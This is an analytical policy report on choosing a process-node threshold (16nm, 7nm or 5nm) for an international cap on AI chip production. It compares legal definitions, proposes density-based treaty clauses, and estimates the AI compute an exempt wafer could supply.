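# Choosing the process-node line for a cap on AI chip production

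## What a production cap limits and why it needs a line

A production cap on AI chips limits how many chips the world's factories may make each year for training and running AI models. Some people who want governments to slow or halt the most advanced AI development have proposed one. Large AI models need thousands of these chips, and only a few factories can make the best ones. States would agree on a total, divide it among producers, and send inspectors to check compliance.

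An agreement to cap AI chip production has to specify which factories' output counts. The newest chip factories, or fabs, make the processors in AI data centres, many of the oldest make simple parts for cars and appliances, and many in between could make either. One way to separate them is by process node, a generation of manufacturing technology named in nanometres, such as 7nm. The line is the oldest node the cap covers. If the cap covers only the newest nodes, designers can use the generation just before them, and the world ends up with more AI computing power than the agreement allows for. If it also covers much older nodes, inspectors have many more fabs to visit, and the cap may also limit the supply of chips for phones and cars.

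### How an AI chip is made

A company such as Nvidia or Google designs the circuit with specialised software and sends the layout to a fab that it usually does not own. The largest such contract manufacturer is TSMC, in Taiwan. The fab builds the circuit on a wafer, a silicon disc usually 300mm across. Lithography machines project the pattern onto the wafer with light, other machines etch material away or deposit new layers, and the cycle repeats many times. American export rules call this stage front-end fabrication, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff explains in *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators*. The finished wafer holds many copies of the circuit, and a saw cuts it into separate dies. A large AI processor needs a die of about 800 square millimetres. Roughly sixty fit on a wafer, and some will be defective.

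A packaging plant then mounts one or more dies next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Other plants test the package and build it into servers. Few firms can do the hardest of these jobs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of enforcement schemes for AI agreements, notes that TSMC dominates advanced packaging, three companies make HBM, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* places chip design mainly in the United States and advanced wafer manufacturing in Taiwan and South Korea, so no government could run a cap alone.

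### What a finer node buys

The number in a node's name once referred to a length on the chip. It no longer matches any one feature, but a smaller number from the same manufacturer still means that more transistors fit into the same area. Nvidia's V100 (2017), A100 (2020) and H100 (2022) processors all have dies of a little over 800 square millimetres, close to the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. The V100 holds about 21 billion transistors on TSMC's 12nm process, the A100 holds 54 billion on 7nm, and the H100 holds 80 billion on a5nm-class process. The wafer size is the same for all three, so a denser process gives more arithmetic circuits per wafer.

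Smaller transistors also give more arithmetic per watt. Switching a transistor on and off takes energy roughly equal to its capacitance multiplied by the square of the voltage, and smaller transistors have less capacitance. Voltage has fallen only slowly since the mid-2000s, so power savings have lagged behind the gains in density. An operator with older chips needs more electricity, cooling and floor space to do the same work, but a government that badly wants computing power can pay these extra costs.

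Some of the progress between those three chips came from better design rather than the node. Nvidia improved the circuits that multiply matrices, the main operation in AI, and moved to shorter number formats that need less hardware per calculation. Designers can use both improvements on an old process. A chip designed today for 16nm could therefore outperform the 16nm chips made in 2016, so the performance of past chips is a poor guide to what exempt fabs could produce.

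| Process | AI chips from it | First in use |
|---|---|---|
| 28nm | Nvidia K80 and M40; Google's first TPU (its in-house AI chip) | 2014–2015 |
| 16/14/12nm | Nvidia P100 and V100; Google TPU v2 and v3; Groq's first processor | 2016–2020 |
| 7nm | Nvidia A100; Google TPU v4; Huawei's Ascend 910 series | 2019–2021 |
| 5nm-class | Nvidia H100 and B200; AMD MI300X | 2022–2024 |

The chips in the older rows are still useful. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its leading language model of 2020, on V100s, and a cap that begins at 7nm would not limit production on the V100's process.

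### The proposals for a cap

Production caps are rare even among plans for strict AI agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight such plans and found caps in two.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. Under Article VI, an international technical body would monitor AI chip production from fabrication onwards, including high-bandwidth memory (HBM), testing, packaging and assembly, and would track each new chip until it is installed in a declared data centre. AI chip production would stop at any facility that cannot be monitored.

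Paragraph 7 allows the treaty's Executive Council to limit the total number of AI chips made each year. The stated aim is to prevent stockpiles while leaving room for replacing worn-out chips and for "modest expansion for approved applications". A stockpile creates a risk of "breakout", in which a state could build up a large supply of properly monitored chips, withdraw from the treaty and use them all for a forbidden project. Monitoring shows the other parties where the chips are, but it does not limit how many a state can accumulate.

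Paragraph 7 lets the Council limit output but does not require it to. The Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts by consensus, so either could block a limit or hold out for a looser one. The paragraph also gives no figure for the limit, and not every version of the draft includes it. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It*, Article VI ends at paragraph 6 and sets no limit on output.

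The treaty defines AI chips by purpose, as circuits "designed primarily for AI computations", and adds hardware that users could repurpose for AI. An annex, not yet written, is meant to make this precise. The definition also sets a process boundary by treating AI chips as a subset of chips made at 28nm or finer. But that boundary serves the whole treaty, including its trade rules, and no argument is given for starting a cap there.

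*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) makes the other proposal, in which countries or blocs allocate quotas to their own manufacturers under an international agreement. It compares this to the US Drug Enforcement Administration's yearly quotas for controlled substances and OPEC's coordination of oil output. A chipmaker would need a licence to produce above a set threshold. If it cheated, it could be fined, lose its licence or lose access to lithography tools and design software. The paper's examples of quota-setters are the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. China is not among them, although a cap without it would leave out a large producer.

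Al Ramiah and colleagues name no process node in their plan for quotas. Authorities would decide what counts as a high-performance AI chip from its computational density, memory bandwidth or score on a standard benchmark, all of which describe a finished chip. But checks would start much earlier, with a tamper-proof log of every batch of wafers, which inspectors would compare with factory output and shipping records. Someone has to decide which fabs must keep the log before there is a chip to benchmark, and a process-node line is a practical way to do so.

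### Capping wafers or capping AI chips

A cap at a given node can take two forms. A wafer cap limits the total number of wafers that fabs process on that node, whatever the chips are for, while an AI-chip cap limits only the AI chips made on it.

The wafer cap is easier to check, because inspectors only have to count wafers and confirm that the fab is running the process it declared. They never need to see a customer's design. But the cap controls AI chip output only indirectly. Suppose a fab processes 100,000 wafers a month on a capped node, 20,000 for AI chips and 80,000 for phones and other products, and governments want to halve the AI output. A cap of 50,000 wafers might not reduce AI output, because AI companies can outbid phone makers for the remaining wafers. The fab would then still process 20,000 AI wafers and turn away phone orders. To be sure of halving AI output, governments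 would have to set the cap at 10,000 wafers, and in the worst case the node would produce no phone chips.

A cap of 10,000 wafers' worth of AI chips achieves this directly without restricting phone makers. But it requires a way to tell AI chips from other chips, which may be harder than it looks. In their notes on production, Scher and colleagues expect small side effects on other industries because today's AI chips are easy to recognise by their large HBM capacity and specialised matrix circuits. However, they concede in their notes on definitions that no clear line separates AI chips from the rest. They propose measuring the combined computing power of a cluster of chips, which works in a data centre but not at a fab, where the dies are not yet part of a cluster.

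The two features that identify AI chips, HBM and matrix circuits, are also less useful at the wafer stage. The packaging plant doesn't add the HBM until later, and most recent phone processors have some matrix circuits too. Sorting AI chips from other chips is probably easy while nobody is trying to cheat, but a binding cap would give designers a reason to make an AI chip look like something else. The latest US export rule already bars fabs from relying on a customer's own specifications to judge how powerful a design is, according to Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*.

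Other plans avoid the sorting problem by going further. Scher and colleagues discuss a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback, though they note that inspectors would still have to confirm that fabs were making only other products. The essay *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* proposes eliminating advanced AI chips and the factories that build them. This limits fabs rather than their output, but it also needs a rule for which fabs are advanced enough to eliminate.

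Where the line should go depends partly on whether the cap applies to wafers or to AI chips. Extending a wafer cap to an older process also caps all the civilian products made on that process, which is a strong reason to cover only the more advanced nodes. A cap on AI chips can cover older processes with less effect on civilian products, provided AI chips can be reliably distinguished from other chips.

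### Leakage, overreach and the names of lines

The name of a line gives the oldest process that it caps. A 7nm line caps 7nm-class and finer processes and exempts everything older.

| Line | Capped | Exempt |
|---|---|---|
| 5nm | 5nm-class and finer | 7nm-class and older |
| 7nm | 7nm-class and finer | 10nm-class, 16/14/12nm and older |
| 16nm | 16/14nm-class and finer | 28nm and other planar processes |

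A line can go wrong in two ways. Leakage is AI compute that comes from exempt processes and weakens the cap. Its possible size on any one exempt process is a product of three numbers:

*wafers per month that could switch to AI chips × working dies per wafer × computing power per die*

Adding up the exempt processes gives the total, usually in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100.

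Whether that total is tolerable depends on how tight the cap is. Suppose exempt fabs could supply 200,000 H100-equivalents a year. That would add only 2% to a quota of 10 million, but 50% to a quota of 400,000. Under a complete ban, it would be all of the new supply. A line that works for a generous cap can therefore exempt too much production for a strict one.

Leakage would also be larger under a cap than it appears in today's market. Hardly anyone now designs a leading AI chip for 16nm, because 5nm-class chips are available and cost less to run for the same work. A cap would make those chips scarce and expensive, which would make older processes more attractive. Continued monitoring would reduce the problem. Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would track AI chips from any process at 28nm or finer, so governments could exempt a process from the cap and still know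 where its AI chips went. But those chips would still add to the stock available for a breakout.

The opposite error is overreach, where the agreement restricts or inspects production that would have added little to AI. This burdens both inspectors and buyers of ordinary chips. The case for monitoring chip production depends on the number of relevant fabs being small. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts that number at fewer than 20, but it grows as the line moves to older processes.

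An American export rule had this effect on a small scale in November 2026. The rule sets a boundary close to a 16nm line, though it is not a production cap. According to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), TSMC decided to halt some Chinese orders at 16nm and finer unless the customer had an American licence, which would leave Chinese designers mostly with 28nm and 40nm. The purpose was to close a route to AI chips, but Morales reported that the rule also threatened chips for smartphones, televisions and cars. Fabs still make large numbers of car and consumer chips on 16nm and 14nm, and a design with few transistors and no HBM was not automatically exempt from the checks, according to InternetUA's *TSMC призупинила постачання чипів через нові обмеження США* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Nikkei Asia. The makers of those chips had to wait while TSMC checked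 whether each order complied, though the rule did not ban the chips outright.

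## Defining 5nm, 7nm and 16nm so that a fab can be classified

TSMC can apply a rule about "16nm and finer" to its own orders because it named its own processes. Inspectors enforcing an international cap would have to apply the same wording to every manufacturer, and each picks its own names, which are purely commercial labels according to WikiChip, an online chip reference. A cap therefore needs a definition that an outsider can check on a wafer.

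### Why names do not work

Chipmakers can easily change a process's name. In 2021 Intel was about to launch a process called 10nm Enhanced SuperFin. It renamed the process Intel 7, as AnandTech reported, and gave the name Intel 4 to what it had called 7nm. Intel (2024) says the new names show more accurately how processes compare across the industry. That is fair, because Intel's 10nm process was about as dense as other companies' 7nm. But WikiChip Fuse's *Intel 2021 Process Technology Update* says the change applied only to future processes, so the version already on sale remained "10nm". A 7nm line based on names would therefore have capped Intel 7 but exempted its close predecessor.

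Samsung announced a 7nm process for its Exynos 9825 phone chip, but the teardown firm TechInsights examined the chip and found little difference from Samsung's 8nm process. TechInsights' *Samsung Exynos 990 7nm EUV Process Analysis* reports that Samsung's real 7nm process appeared in a later chip. Samsung had a commercial reason to choose the smaller number, but a cap would give companies a reason to choose a larger one.

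SMIC, China's most advanced contract manufacturer, has made Huawei's recent phone chips on processes known as N+2 and N+3. Neither name includes a nanometre figure, so a treaty's reference to "7nm" could not be matched to them by name.

Returning to the industry's original definition would not solve the problem, because it now ranks processes in the wrong order. In 1994 a node meant half the pitch (the distance from one line to the next) of the tightest layer on the chip, usually a wiring layer. Gargini (2023), who chairs the industry's main technology roadmap, complains in *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues* that companies have since chosen whatever definition suited them. Gargini puts the most advanced processes of 2023 at about 12nm under the old definition and the industry's "28nm" at 45nm or more. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*,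 measured a pitch of 32.5nm in the tightest wiring of SMIC's N+3, against 36nm in the chips Intel ships from its 18A process. The old definition would therefore make N+3 a 16nm process and 18A an 18nm one, even though 18A is far more advanced.

### What the processes measure

Engineers usually compare logic processes by three measures. Gate pitch is the distance from one transistor's gate to the next, metal pitch is the distance between neighbouring wires, and density is the number of transistors that fit in a square millimetre of standard logic.

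| Process | Gate pitch (nm) | Tightest metal pitch (nm) | Density (million transistors per mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC 16nm | 90 | 64 | about 28 |
| Samsung 8nm | 64 | 44 | 61 |
| SMIC N+2 | 63 | 40 | 78–93 |
| TSMC 7nm | 57 | 40 | 91 |
| Intel 10nm (later Intel 7) | 54 | 36 | 101 |
| TSMC 6nm | 57 | 40 | 108 |
| SMIC N+3 | 57 | 32.5 | 113 |
| Intel 4 | 50 | 30 | 123 |
| Samsung 5nm | 54–57 | 36 | 127 |
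| TSMC 5nm | 51 | 28 | 138 |

The Intel 10nm figures come from TechInsights' *Intel 10nm Logic Process Analysis* (2018), the Samsung 8nm figures from WikiChip Fuse's *VLSI 2018* (2018), and the last three rows from WikiChip's *5 nm lithography process*. Ahmad and Wagner measured TSMC's 6nm and SMIC's N+3, and the N+2 row is calculated from the percentages by which they found N+3 had shrunk relative to N+2. The pitches for TSMC's 16nm are the company's own figures, and the density is WikiChip's 7nm figure divided by the 3.3-fold improvement that TSMC claimed over 16nm.

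Intel's 10nm process is denser than TSMC's 7nm and about 65% denser than Samsung's 8nm, although its name suggests the oldest technology of the three. In this report it counts as a 7nm-class process, so a cap set at 7nm should cover it.

Manufacturers' own figures need checking too. Samsung's technical papers gave its 10nm process a gate pitch of 64nm, but WikiChip Fuse confirmed through Qualcomm, a customer, that the real figure was 68nm. Density also depends on which circuits an analyst counts. TSMC sells two sets of building blocks for its 7nm process, a compact set and a faster, larger one. WikiChip calculates 91 million transistors per square millimetre for the compact set and 65 million for the faster one, and the lower figure is barely above the density of Samsung's 8nm process. A legal definition based on density therefore has to state which set to use.

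### The legal definitions in use

American export rules contain the definition closest to a 16nm line. A logic chip is an "advanced-node integrated circuit" if it has either "a non-planar transistor architecture" or a production "technology node" of "16/14 nanometers or less".

In a planar transistor, the gate lies across a flat strip of silicon and switches the current beneath it. In a FinFET, the strip stands upright as a thin fin and the gate wraps around three of its sides, which gives better control of the current. In the newest transistors, the gate surrounds the silicon on all sides. Both later designs are non-planar, so any chip that uses either one counts as advanced, whatever its maker calls the process.

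The number in the second condition needs a source. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added a definition of the "16/14 nanometer node" that refers to a figure in the 2016 edition of the roadmap's "More Moore" white paper. A company cannot change that figure by renaming its process. But a roadmap sets out what engineers expect to build, and factories may build something different.

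The Bureau had just run into this problem with memory chips. In December 2024 it replaced the phrase "18 nm half-pitch" with the values that the roadmap gave for such memory, including a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. Six weeks later it lowered the density threshold to 0.20, because real chips of that generation were less dense than in the roadmap's theoretical model and the first version had therefore missed factories that the Bureau meant to cover.

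A 7nm line tied to the roadmap could fail in the same way. WikiChip lists the 2017 edition's values for "7nm" as a gate pitch of 48nm and a metal pitch of 28nm. TSMC's 7nm process is well above both, at 57nm and 40nm, and even its 5nm process has a larger gate pitch than the listed value. A treaty that used those values as its threshold would exempt much of what it was meant to cap. The American rule avoids the worst of this problem at 16nm because its first condition covers any process that makes transistors with fins.

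The 2025 rule applies the same two conditions to "applicable advanced logic integrated circuits". Contract manufacturers must presume that these are restricted data-centre chips unless a trusted designer vouches for them or the transistor count is low enough. The Bureau chose the node as a test partly because a fab can verify it immediately for its own output, but an inspector from another country starts without that knowledge. The wider term, "advanced-node integrated circuit", also includes advanced memory chips, so a treaty that copied the whole definition would cap memory fabs as well. A cap on AI processors should use only the logic part of the definition.

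The CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip manufacturing, sets the boundary by defining older chips. It limits how far subsidised companies may expand in countries such as China, with looser limits for "legacy" chips. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Legacy semiconductor* classifies logic as legacy if it belongs to the "28-nanometer generation or older", which it explains as "a gate length of 28 nanometers or more for a planar transistor".

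The explanation treats the generation and the gate length as the same thing, but they can differ. James, in *A Quick Look at 14-nm and 10-nm Devices*, found gates about 22nm long on an Intel 14nm chip. If a company sold a planar process as 28nm and its gates measured 26nm, the process would meet the first half of the definition and fail the second. A treaty should not present these two tests as one.

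The basic rule has three exceptions. A chip is never legacy if it has fins or gate-all-around transistors, uses advanced 3D packaging, or is critical to national security. An inspector can see the transistor type on a wafer, but 3D packaging happens later at a packaging plant, and whether a chip is critical to national security depends on who uses it. The rule also lets the Commerce Secretary name further legacy chips by public notice. A treaty could use a similar procedure to update its definitions without reopening the whole text.

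The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a boundary of 28nm or finer for "advanced computer chips", a term it uses in its rules on trade with countries outside the treaty. A broad definition is less disruptive in a trade rule, where it restricts sales to a few outsiders, than in a production cap, where it would restrict everyone's supply. The draft also relies on the node's name, so even its trade rules would need a definition based on measurements.

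### Hard cases

The three definitions disagree most about the processes between 28nm and 16nm.

| Process | "Advanced" under US export rules? | "Legacy" under the CHIPS Act rule? | "Advanced" under the draft treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28nm planar | No | Yes | Yes |
| 22nm FD-SOI (planar) | No | No | Yes |
| TSMC 20nm (planar) | No | No | Yes |
| Intel 22nm (fins) | Yes | No | Yes |
| TSMC 12nm (fins) | Yes | No | Yes |
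| Samsung 8nm, TSMC 6nm and 4nm (fins) | Yes | No | Yes |

A 28nm chip is "legacy" in American law and "advanced" in the draft treaty, so negotiators who used either word without defining it could wrongly believe they had agreed.

FD-SOI, or fully depleted silicon-on-insulator, places a flat transistor on a very thin film of silicon above an insulating layer. The 22nm version is nominally finer than 28nm but has no fins. American export rules do not cover it, the CHIPS Act rule does not accept it as legacy, and a 16nm line as defined here exempts it. TSMC's 20nm process is treated the same way, though it is closer to the boundary because it differs from TSMC's 16nm process mainly in its transistor. TechInsights gives the 20nm process a metal pitch of 64nm, the same as the 16nm process.

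Intel's 22nm process has the opposite problem, because its name suggests an older generation than 16nm but its transistors already have fins. Intel's *14 nm technology fact sheet* describes the 14nm process as the second generation of FinFET and lists a metal pitch of 80nm for the generation before it, which is looser than that of TSMC's planar 20nm. A cap on all FinFET processes would therefore cover Intel's 22nm but exempt TSMC's 20nm, which has finer wiring. This may be acceptable for a test that inspectors can apply without argument.

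The second half of the American definition covers the rarer case of an advanced process without fins. GlobalFoundries, an American contract manufacturer, announced one in 2016, a planar 12nm process called 12FDX. A rule based only on fins would exempt such a process, however dense it was. TSMC's 12nm process has fins, and WikiChip describes it as an enhanced version of 16nm, so a 16nm line would cap it and a 7nm line would exempt it.

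None of the three definitions helps with a line at 7nm or 5nm, because they all group 8nm, 6nm and 4nm together. Samsung's 8nm is an extension of its 10nm process, so it should be exempt under a 7nm line. TSMC's 6nm is a variant of its 7nm process, so it should be capped under a 7nm line and exempt under a 5nm line. TSMC's and Samsung's 4nm processes are refinements of their 5nm ones and are capped under a line at 5nm, 7nm or 16nm. TSMC has both an N4 process and a 4N process, and WikiChip lists 4N with the 5nm family.

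A single package can also contain dies from several processes. Intel's Meteor Lake laptop processor combines a die made on Intel 4 with dies from TSMC's 5nm and 6nm processes. American export rules count only the transistors on dies that are non-planar or at 16/14nm or finer. The CHIPS Act rule is stricter, since even two planar 28nm dies lose their legacy status if they are bonded on top of each other. A production cap can avoid having to classify mixed packages by classifying each wafer at the fab, before packaging. Under a 5nm line, the cap would count the wafers for Meteor Lake's Intel 4 and TSMC 5nm dies but not the 6nm wafers.

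The definition should measure transistor density on each die separately, even when dies are stacked. Huawei plans to split logic across several dies bonded face to face, and its roadmap reaches 295 million transistors per square millimetre by 2031. Ahmad and Wagner point out that this figure adds up the layers within the package's footprint, so each die could be far less dense. If a treaty measured density the same way, a stack of dies from exempt fabs could be mistaken for the product of a capped one.

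### Why 5nm needs a density figure

Inspectors can apply a 16nm line by checking whether a chip's transistors are flat or have fins. Foundries such as TSMC and Samsung switched from flat transistors to fins at that generation, and a cross-section under an electron microscope shows which kind a chip has. A manufacturer cannot stay exempt by making a transistor partway between the two.

No comparable feature separates 7nm from 5nm, since both generations use fins. Gate pitch fails as a test because WikiChip gives two values for Samsung's 5nm process, 57nm and 54nm, and both also occur at 7nm. Metal pitch fails because Intel ships 18A with a 36nm pitch, the same as its old 10nm process. At 5nm, TSMC introduced a way of placing the gate's electrical contact that saves space, but SMIC's N+3 has it too. EUV lithography also fails as a test, because TSMC's 6nm process uses it and SMIC reached a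 similar density without it.

Density works better because it combines all of these changes into one number. Engineers build logic out of standard cells, small blocks of equal height that sit in rows. The usual measure takes two typical cells and gives 60% of the weight to a NAND gate, a simple circuit of four transistors, and 40% to a scan flip-flop, which stores one bit. With a flip-flop of 32 transistors, which reproduces Ahmad and Wagner's results, the formula is:

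*density = 0.6 × (4 ÷ area of the NAND gate) + 0.4 × (32 ÷ area of the flip-flop)*

A cell's area is its height multiplied by its width. According to SemiWiki, the NAND gate is three gate pitches wide and the flip-flop is nineteen if a narrow gap separates neighbouring cells. A wide gap makes each cell one gate pitch wider.

TSMC's 6nm process has a gate pitch of 57nm, a cell height of 240nm and narrow gaps. The NAND gate therefore covers 3 × 57 × 240 = 41,040 square nanometres, giving 97.5 million transistors per square millimetre. The flip-flop covers 259,920 square nanometres, giving 123.1 million transistors per square millimetre. The weighted average is 107.7 million, which matches Ahmad and Wagner's figure. Wide gaps with the same pitch and height give 90.6 million, close to WikiChip's figure for the original 7nm process. A fab can therefore increase density by almost a fifth without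 changing its gate pitch or cell height, and a definition based on pitch would not reflect that gain. Gap width also explains the range for SMIC's N+2, which is 78 million with wide gaps and 93 million with narrow ones.

The gap between 7nm and 5nm is narrow even on this measure. SMIC's N+3 has 113 million transistors per square millimetre and Intel 4 has 123 million, a difference of 9%. Other measurements support putting N+3 on the 7nm side, and TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* found it significantly less scaled than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. But new processes could fall within the gap. Reducing N+3's gate pitch from 57nm to 54nm, which Intel achieved years ago, would raise its density to about 120 million. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a further generation, with shorter cells as well, could reach 138 million, the same as TSMC's 5nm. A manufacturer could also legally design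 a process to stop just short of the threshold, but the threshold would still limit the density of exempt chips, which a limit based on process names cannot do.

### Model clauses

The table gives a possible clause for each line. The thresholds of 70 and 118 million each lie between known processes. The 35 million threshold in the first clause is a safeguard against very dense planar processes and leaves 28nm, 22nm FD-SOI and TSMC's 20nm exempt.

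| Line | Model clause | Closest exempt process | Closest capped process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16nm | "The cap covers every wafer of logic with non-planar transistors, and every wafer of planar logic from a process that reaches 35 million transistors per mm²." | TSMC 20nm | Intel 22nm |
| 7nm | "The cap covers every wafer of logic from a process that reaches 70 million transistors per mm²." | Samsung 8nm (61 million) | SMIC N+2 (78–93 million) |
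| 5nm | "The cap covers every wafer of logic from a process that reaches 118 million transistors per mm²." | SMIC N+3 (113 million) | Intel 4 (123 million) |

An annex would set out the density formula and state that it applies to each die separately and to the most compact cells that the process can make, whether or not the fab offers them to customers. If the formula covered only the cells on offer, a fab could withdraw the compact cells of a 7nm process, sell only the faster ones at 65 million transistors per square millimetre, and claim exemption under a 7nm line. The annex should also define a covered fab as one that runs at least one capped process, since many fabs run several processes. Inspectors would visit the whole fab but count only the wafers on capped processes.

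For a 16nm line, an inspector would take a wafer from production, cut a thin slice across the transistors and look for fins under an electron microscope. The inspector would need to calculate density only if the transistors were planar.

For the other two lines, the inspector would measure the gate pitch, the cell height and the gaps between cells, then calculate the density. The fab's design rules, which describe for customers what the process can print, would show whether more compact cells are possible. The inspector could check those rules against the wafer. TSMC's compact 7nm cells are eight fin pitches high and its faster ones ten, so if a chip with tall cells has a fin pitch of 30nm, shorter cells are probably feasible. Even at the faster cells' wider gate pitch of 64nm, a cell eight fin pitches high with narrow gaps would give about 96 million transistors per square millimetre, well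 above the 7nm threshold.

Commercial laboratories already make these measurements without the manufacturer's help. TechInsights identified SMIC's N+2 as a 7nm process from the gate pitch, fin pitch and lower wiring layers of a phone chip. This weakens the objection that inspections would expose trade secrets, at least for chips sold openly, because a competitor can buy the phone and pay for the same figures.

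The measurements still take skill. Ahmad and Wagner tried to cut into the graphics processor of a Huawei chip but hit the memory next to it, where they found a strange pattern of fins. They also warn that their fin measurements, from a handful of cuts, are approximate. An error of 1nm in gate pitch and 3nm in cell height would change N+3's calculated density by about 3%. That hardly matters at the 7nm line, where Samsung's 8nm is 13% below the threshold. At the 5nm line, the nearest processes are only about 4% away on either side, so inspectors would have to take several samples and average the gate pitch across a long row of gates.

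Inspectors would also have to return whenever a fab introduced a new set of cells. Samsung's 5nm process is about 1.3 times as dense as its 7nm, and WikiChip attributes the gain to a new cell library and other space-saving layout changes. A fab that had passed inspection as exempt could cross a 5nm line by making similar changes, with little visible difference on the factory floor.

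## How much AI compute a wafer yields on each process

After defining which wafers are exempt, governments need to know how much AI compute an exempt wafer could supply. That depends on how many working dies it holds and how fast each die is. Both can be estimated from public figures, though the number of working dies is less certain than their speed.

### The calculation

The first step is to count the whole dies that fit on a wafer. A common approximation is:

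*gross dies = πd² ÷ 4S − πd ÷ √(2S)*

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the die's area. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. The H100's die covers 814 square millimetres, so on a 300mm wafer the two terms come to 86.8 and 23.4, which leaves 63 whole dies.

Some of those dies will have defects. If defects land at random, the share of dies with none is:

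*yield = e^(−A × D)*

where A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. One defect in every ten square centimetres sounds low, but it leaves only 44% of dies the size of the H100's perfect. A die a quarter of that size would have a yield of 82% on the same wafer.

Chipmakers can also sell many of the imperfect dies. The H100's die has 144 processing blocks, of which Nvidia switches on 132 (NVIDIA, 2022), and the A100 uses 108 of its 128 (NVIDIA, 2020). A defect inside one block rarely ruins the chip, because Nvidia can leave that block off. If the blocks fill 60% of the die, for example, only defects in the other 40% are fatal, and the usable yield rises from 44% to 72%.

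The last step converts usable dies into H100-equivalents:

*H100-equivalents per wafer = gross dies × usable yield × (operations per second per die ÷ 989 trillion)*

Yield is the least certain number in the formula. Chipmakers do not disclose it, so Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates it from public specifications and analysts' reports. The figures below assume a usable yield of 60% for the largest dies on every process. This probably understates yield on the older processes, where engineers have had years to remove the causes of defects. At 80%, each wafer would supply a third more compute.

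### Results for real chips

Nvidia's V100, A100 and H100 are easy to compare because their dies are almost the same size. Nvidia's datasheets give 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second at 300 watts for the V100 and 312 trillion at 400 watts for the A100. For the H100, Nvidia first announced a rounded, preliminary figure of 1,000 trillion and later settled on 989 trillion. Gwennap's *Nvidia Hopper Leaps Ahead* puts the H100's power at 700 watts.

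Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for the A100 and H100, but these apply only when the chip can skip weights that are zero. The calculation leaves them out. When Nvidia launched the A100, it said that using this technique in training without losing accuracy was an open research problem.

| Chip | Process | Die area (mm²) | Gross dies | Trillion operations per second | H100-equivalents per wafer | Chip power per H100-equivalent |
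|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 5nm-class | 814 | 63 | 989 | 38 | 0.7 kW |
| Nvidia A100 | 7nm | 826 | 62 | 312 | 12 | 1.3 kW |
| Nvidia V100 | 12nm | 815 | 63 | 125 | 5 | 2.4 kW |
| Google's first TPU | 28nm | up to 331 | 177 | 23 (integers only) | 3 | 3.2 kW |
| Nvidia K80 (one of two dies) | 28nm | 561 | 98 | 2.8 (32-bit) | 0.2 | 53 kW |

The 28nm dies are smaller, so a smaller share of them contain a defect. Their rows assume the defect density that would give the H100 a 60% yield with no salvage, about 0.063 per square centimetre. This gives yields of 81% for the TPU and 70% for the K80.

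A 12nm wafer of V100s supplies about an eighth as much compute as a 5nm-class wafer of H100s, but that is still a lot. Scher and colleagues would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. One 5nm-class wafer has more than twice that much compute, and four 12nm wafers also exceed the limit.

Scher and colleagues would also ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Using chips made on an older process would delay a run of that size by a few days. A state that could link all the chips from 1,000 wafers and run them at 40% of their peak speed would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 18 hours with H100s, two and a half days with A100s, and six days with V100s.

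The price of silicon is not much of a deterrent either. Epoch AI puts a 4nm wafer at about $18,500, or roughly $490 of silicon per H100-equivalent. A model from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts a 7nm wafer at $9,346, or about $790 per H100-equivalent (reported in CSET's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000*). Wafers at 12nm cost less than those at 7nm, so the silicon for an H100-equivalent costs less than $2,000 at 12nm. A finished H100 cost around $31,000 in 2025, according to the prices Scher and colleagues use. An older process adds more to the cost of memory, packaging and servers, because it takes more chips to match an H100 and each chip needs its own.

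### What a 16nm line leaves free

A 16nm line exempts 28nm chips, and the two in the table, the K80 and the TPU, differ by a factor of 17 in compute per wafer. Google was using both in its data centres in 2015. The K80 is a general-purpose graphics processor, while the TPU does little except multiply matrices of 8-bit integers, at 92 trillion operations per second. The table uses the TPU's speed on 16-bit integers, which is a quarter of that.

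*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) compared the TPU with the K80 on six of Google's own applications and found the TPU about 15 times as fast on average. Jouppi (2024) explains that most of the energy in a conventional processor goes to control circuits and to moving numbers in and out of memory. The TPU cuts that overhead more than tenfold by passing numbers directly from one arithmetic unit to the next across a 256 by 256 grid. This design did not need a newer process, and Google designed, built and deployed the chip in only 15 months.

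CSET's *AI Chips* estimates that older or general-purpose chips can cost tens to thousands of times more for the same AI work. The comparison at 28nm suggests that much of the extra cost at the upper end of that range comes from the general-purpose design, so a line based on the process would not impose that part.

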